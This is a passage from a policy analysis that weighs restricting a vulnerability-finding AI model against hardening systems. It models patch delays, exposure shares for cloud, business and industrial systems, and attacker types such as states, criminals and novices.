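Hardening helps no matter how short the delay is. Attackers who arrive before the fixes find every system exposed whatever h is, but faster installation gives them less time to attack. With h at 30 days, a fixable system waits on average about 114 days for its fix, 71 for the release and 43 for installation. Halving h reduces the average wait to about 93 days, which shortens systems' exposure even to an attacker who had the capability on day 0.

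Faster patching doesn't protect the unfixable share u, so owners have to isolate or replace that equipment. If operators isolate half of the unfixable industrial equipment, exposure falls from 51 to 31 percent, a larger drop than from either sixty more days or installing patches twice as fast. This assumes that the barriers always hold. If attackers get through one barrier in five, exposure is 35 percent, and more layers can reduce it further, as in the earlier calculation for layers.

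A lot of industrial equipment could still be isolated from the internet. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* counted nearly 20 million industrial devices visible on the public internet. The company sells firewalls, so it may have an interest in a high count, and a visible device is not necessarily vulnerable. Still, few pump controllers need to be publicly visible.

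### What the formula leaves out

**Fixes that inform attackers.** The formula assumes that attackers can't exploit the flaws until they get a model like the defenders'. But once the fixes are public, attackers can study them with the tools they already have. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* puts the 2025 median time from disclosure to a public exploit for industrial flaws at 24 days. If attackers exploit a flaw 24 days after its fix comes out, their attacks begin on day 95, when 62 percent of ordinary systems are exposed. Sixty more days of restriction would not change that figure, but halving h would lower it to 40 percent.

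Restriction could still help if it kept attackers from the models that make fixes easy to study. Keeping them away is getting harder. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash needed only eight hours to build the $20 exploit chain described earlier.

Many flaws take longer to be exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its first listing as exploited, down from 120 days in 2025. At 80 days, attackers would get the new model before they exploited the published fix, and the original 27 percent would still apply. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, and together they suggest that restriction protects owners from some flaws long after the fix is published but hardly protects them from others.

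Defenders don't find every new flaw on day 0. If they find one on day 60, the fix comes out on day 131, and 78 percent of systems are still exposed when attackers arrive 12 days later. If they find flaws at a steady rate through all 143 days, average exposure is about 77 percent. The 27 percent figure therefore applies to the flaws that defenders find earliest.

The number of flaws also affects how fast people can fix them. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organizations fixed more flaws in 2025 than ever before, and that the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. But the number of cases grew by 78 percent in a year, and the share still open after four weeks rose from 27 to 35 percent. A model that finds many more flaws could therefore increase h even while it helps with each repair.

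Developers may not fix flaws fast enough. VulnCheck reports that Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings by Anthropic's count but only 126 published entries in the public catalog of flaws. Some findings were probably duplicates, and developers may have fixed others without publishing an entry. Even so, many flaws may still have been unfixed when attackers got a comparable model. For any such flaw, L was shorter than d.

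Each stronger model arrives before owners have finished the repairs prompted by the previous one. OpenAI gave its "Critical" rating to two models 65 days apart, less time than PHP's developers needed for one difficult repair. If overlapping repairs doubled d to 142 days, the fixes would come out one day before attackers arrived, and 98 percent of systems would be exposed. Such frequent releases make lasting protection more valuable. A barrier around a pump controller can help against several generations of models, while a patch usually fixes one flaw.

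Nobody knows the delay L in advance. If it is equally likely to be 83 or 203 days, the average is still 143 days, but expected exposure rises from 27 to 46 percent, because a delay 60 days shorter than average adds more exposure than one 60 days longer removes. Planners should therefore prepare for a delay shorter than their best estimate.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also treats the times as random. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute model, defenders have only a one-in-nine chance of finishing first, even if the developer never releases the model. With the averages used here, 114 days for defenders and 143 for attackers, the paper's formula gives defenders about a 56 percent chance, so a 29-day average lead leaves them with only slightly better than even odds. This is only a rough check, because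 the formula assumes that a side that hasn't yet finished has the same chance of finishing each day.

A state that develops or steals an equivalent model has an L close to zero. Suppose such states account for 20 percent of the expected harm. Weighted by harm, exposure is then about 42 percent at the start and 31 percent after sixty more days of restriction. That drop comes entirely from the other attackers. Commey adds that restriction can make matters worse if capable attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, because it then mainly delays the defenders.

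The formula counts a hospital and a hobbyist's website equally. Suppose 5 percent of systems account for half of the possible harm. If defenders reduce exposure among those systems from 27 to 10 percent and change nothing else, the overall share of exposed systems falls only from 27 to 26 percent, but the share weighted by harm falls to about 19 percent. Giving a model first to the people who protect such systems can therefore achieve more than one would expect from the overall share alone.

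The same applies to flaws. VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only one of the 126 published Glasswing flaws. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* says that repairing 27 percent of industrial flaws would reduce practical risk only a little.

Attackers don't always need a software flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches in its 2025 data began with one. The calculation doesn't cover the other 69 percent, which include breaches that began with a stolen password.

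### Attackers and systems compared

The type of system mostly determines h and u. A cloud provider can install a fix for all its customers, so its h may be only a few days and its u close to zero. If h is three days, exposure falls to about 13 percent after nine days, and the provider gains little from a long restriction. Ordinary businesses have values close to those the calculation starts with. Industrial operators have a high u and need more than patches.

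The type of attacker mostly determines L. For states it may be close to zero. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes several state-aligned groups that collected configuration and alarm files in 2025 to learn how to interfere with physical processes. Criminals can use an open-weight model soon after its release, and Dragos reports a 49 percent rise in the number of ransomware groups able to reach industrial networks.

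Novices usually have to wait longer, and safeguards that an expert could remove may still stop them. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the lowest assumed misuse by low-skilled attackers, and in 38 percent of those with the highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they support restricting access where novices would do much of the harm.

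In the table, hardening includes isolation and replacement as well as patching.

| Attackers | Cloud services | Ordinary businesses | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Hardening. States may already have a model, but providers can install fixes for all their customers. | Hardening. Restriction hardly delays states, while faster patching shortens the time they have to attack. | Hardening, mainly isolation and replacement. Patches can't reach much of the equipment. |
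| Criminals | Hardening. Providers need only days to install a fix, so a longer restriction adds little. | About equal. Sixty more days and twice-as-fast installation have similar effects if defenders keep access. | Hardening, mainly isolation. Restriction gives operators time to build the barriers. |
| Novices | Hardening. Providers can usually install fixes before novices get a usable tool. | Restriction. Novices depend on other people's models and tools, and many businesses are slow to patch. | Hardening. Correcting settings and taking control panels offline stops attacks that need no strong model. |
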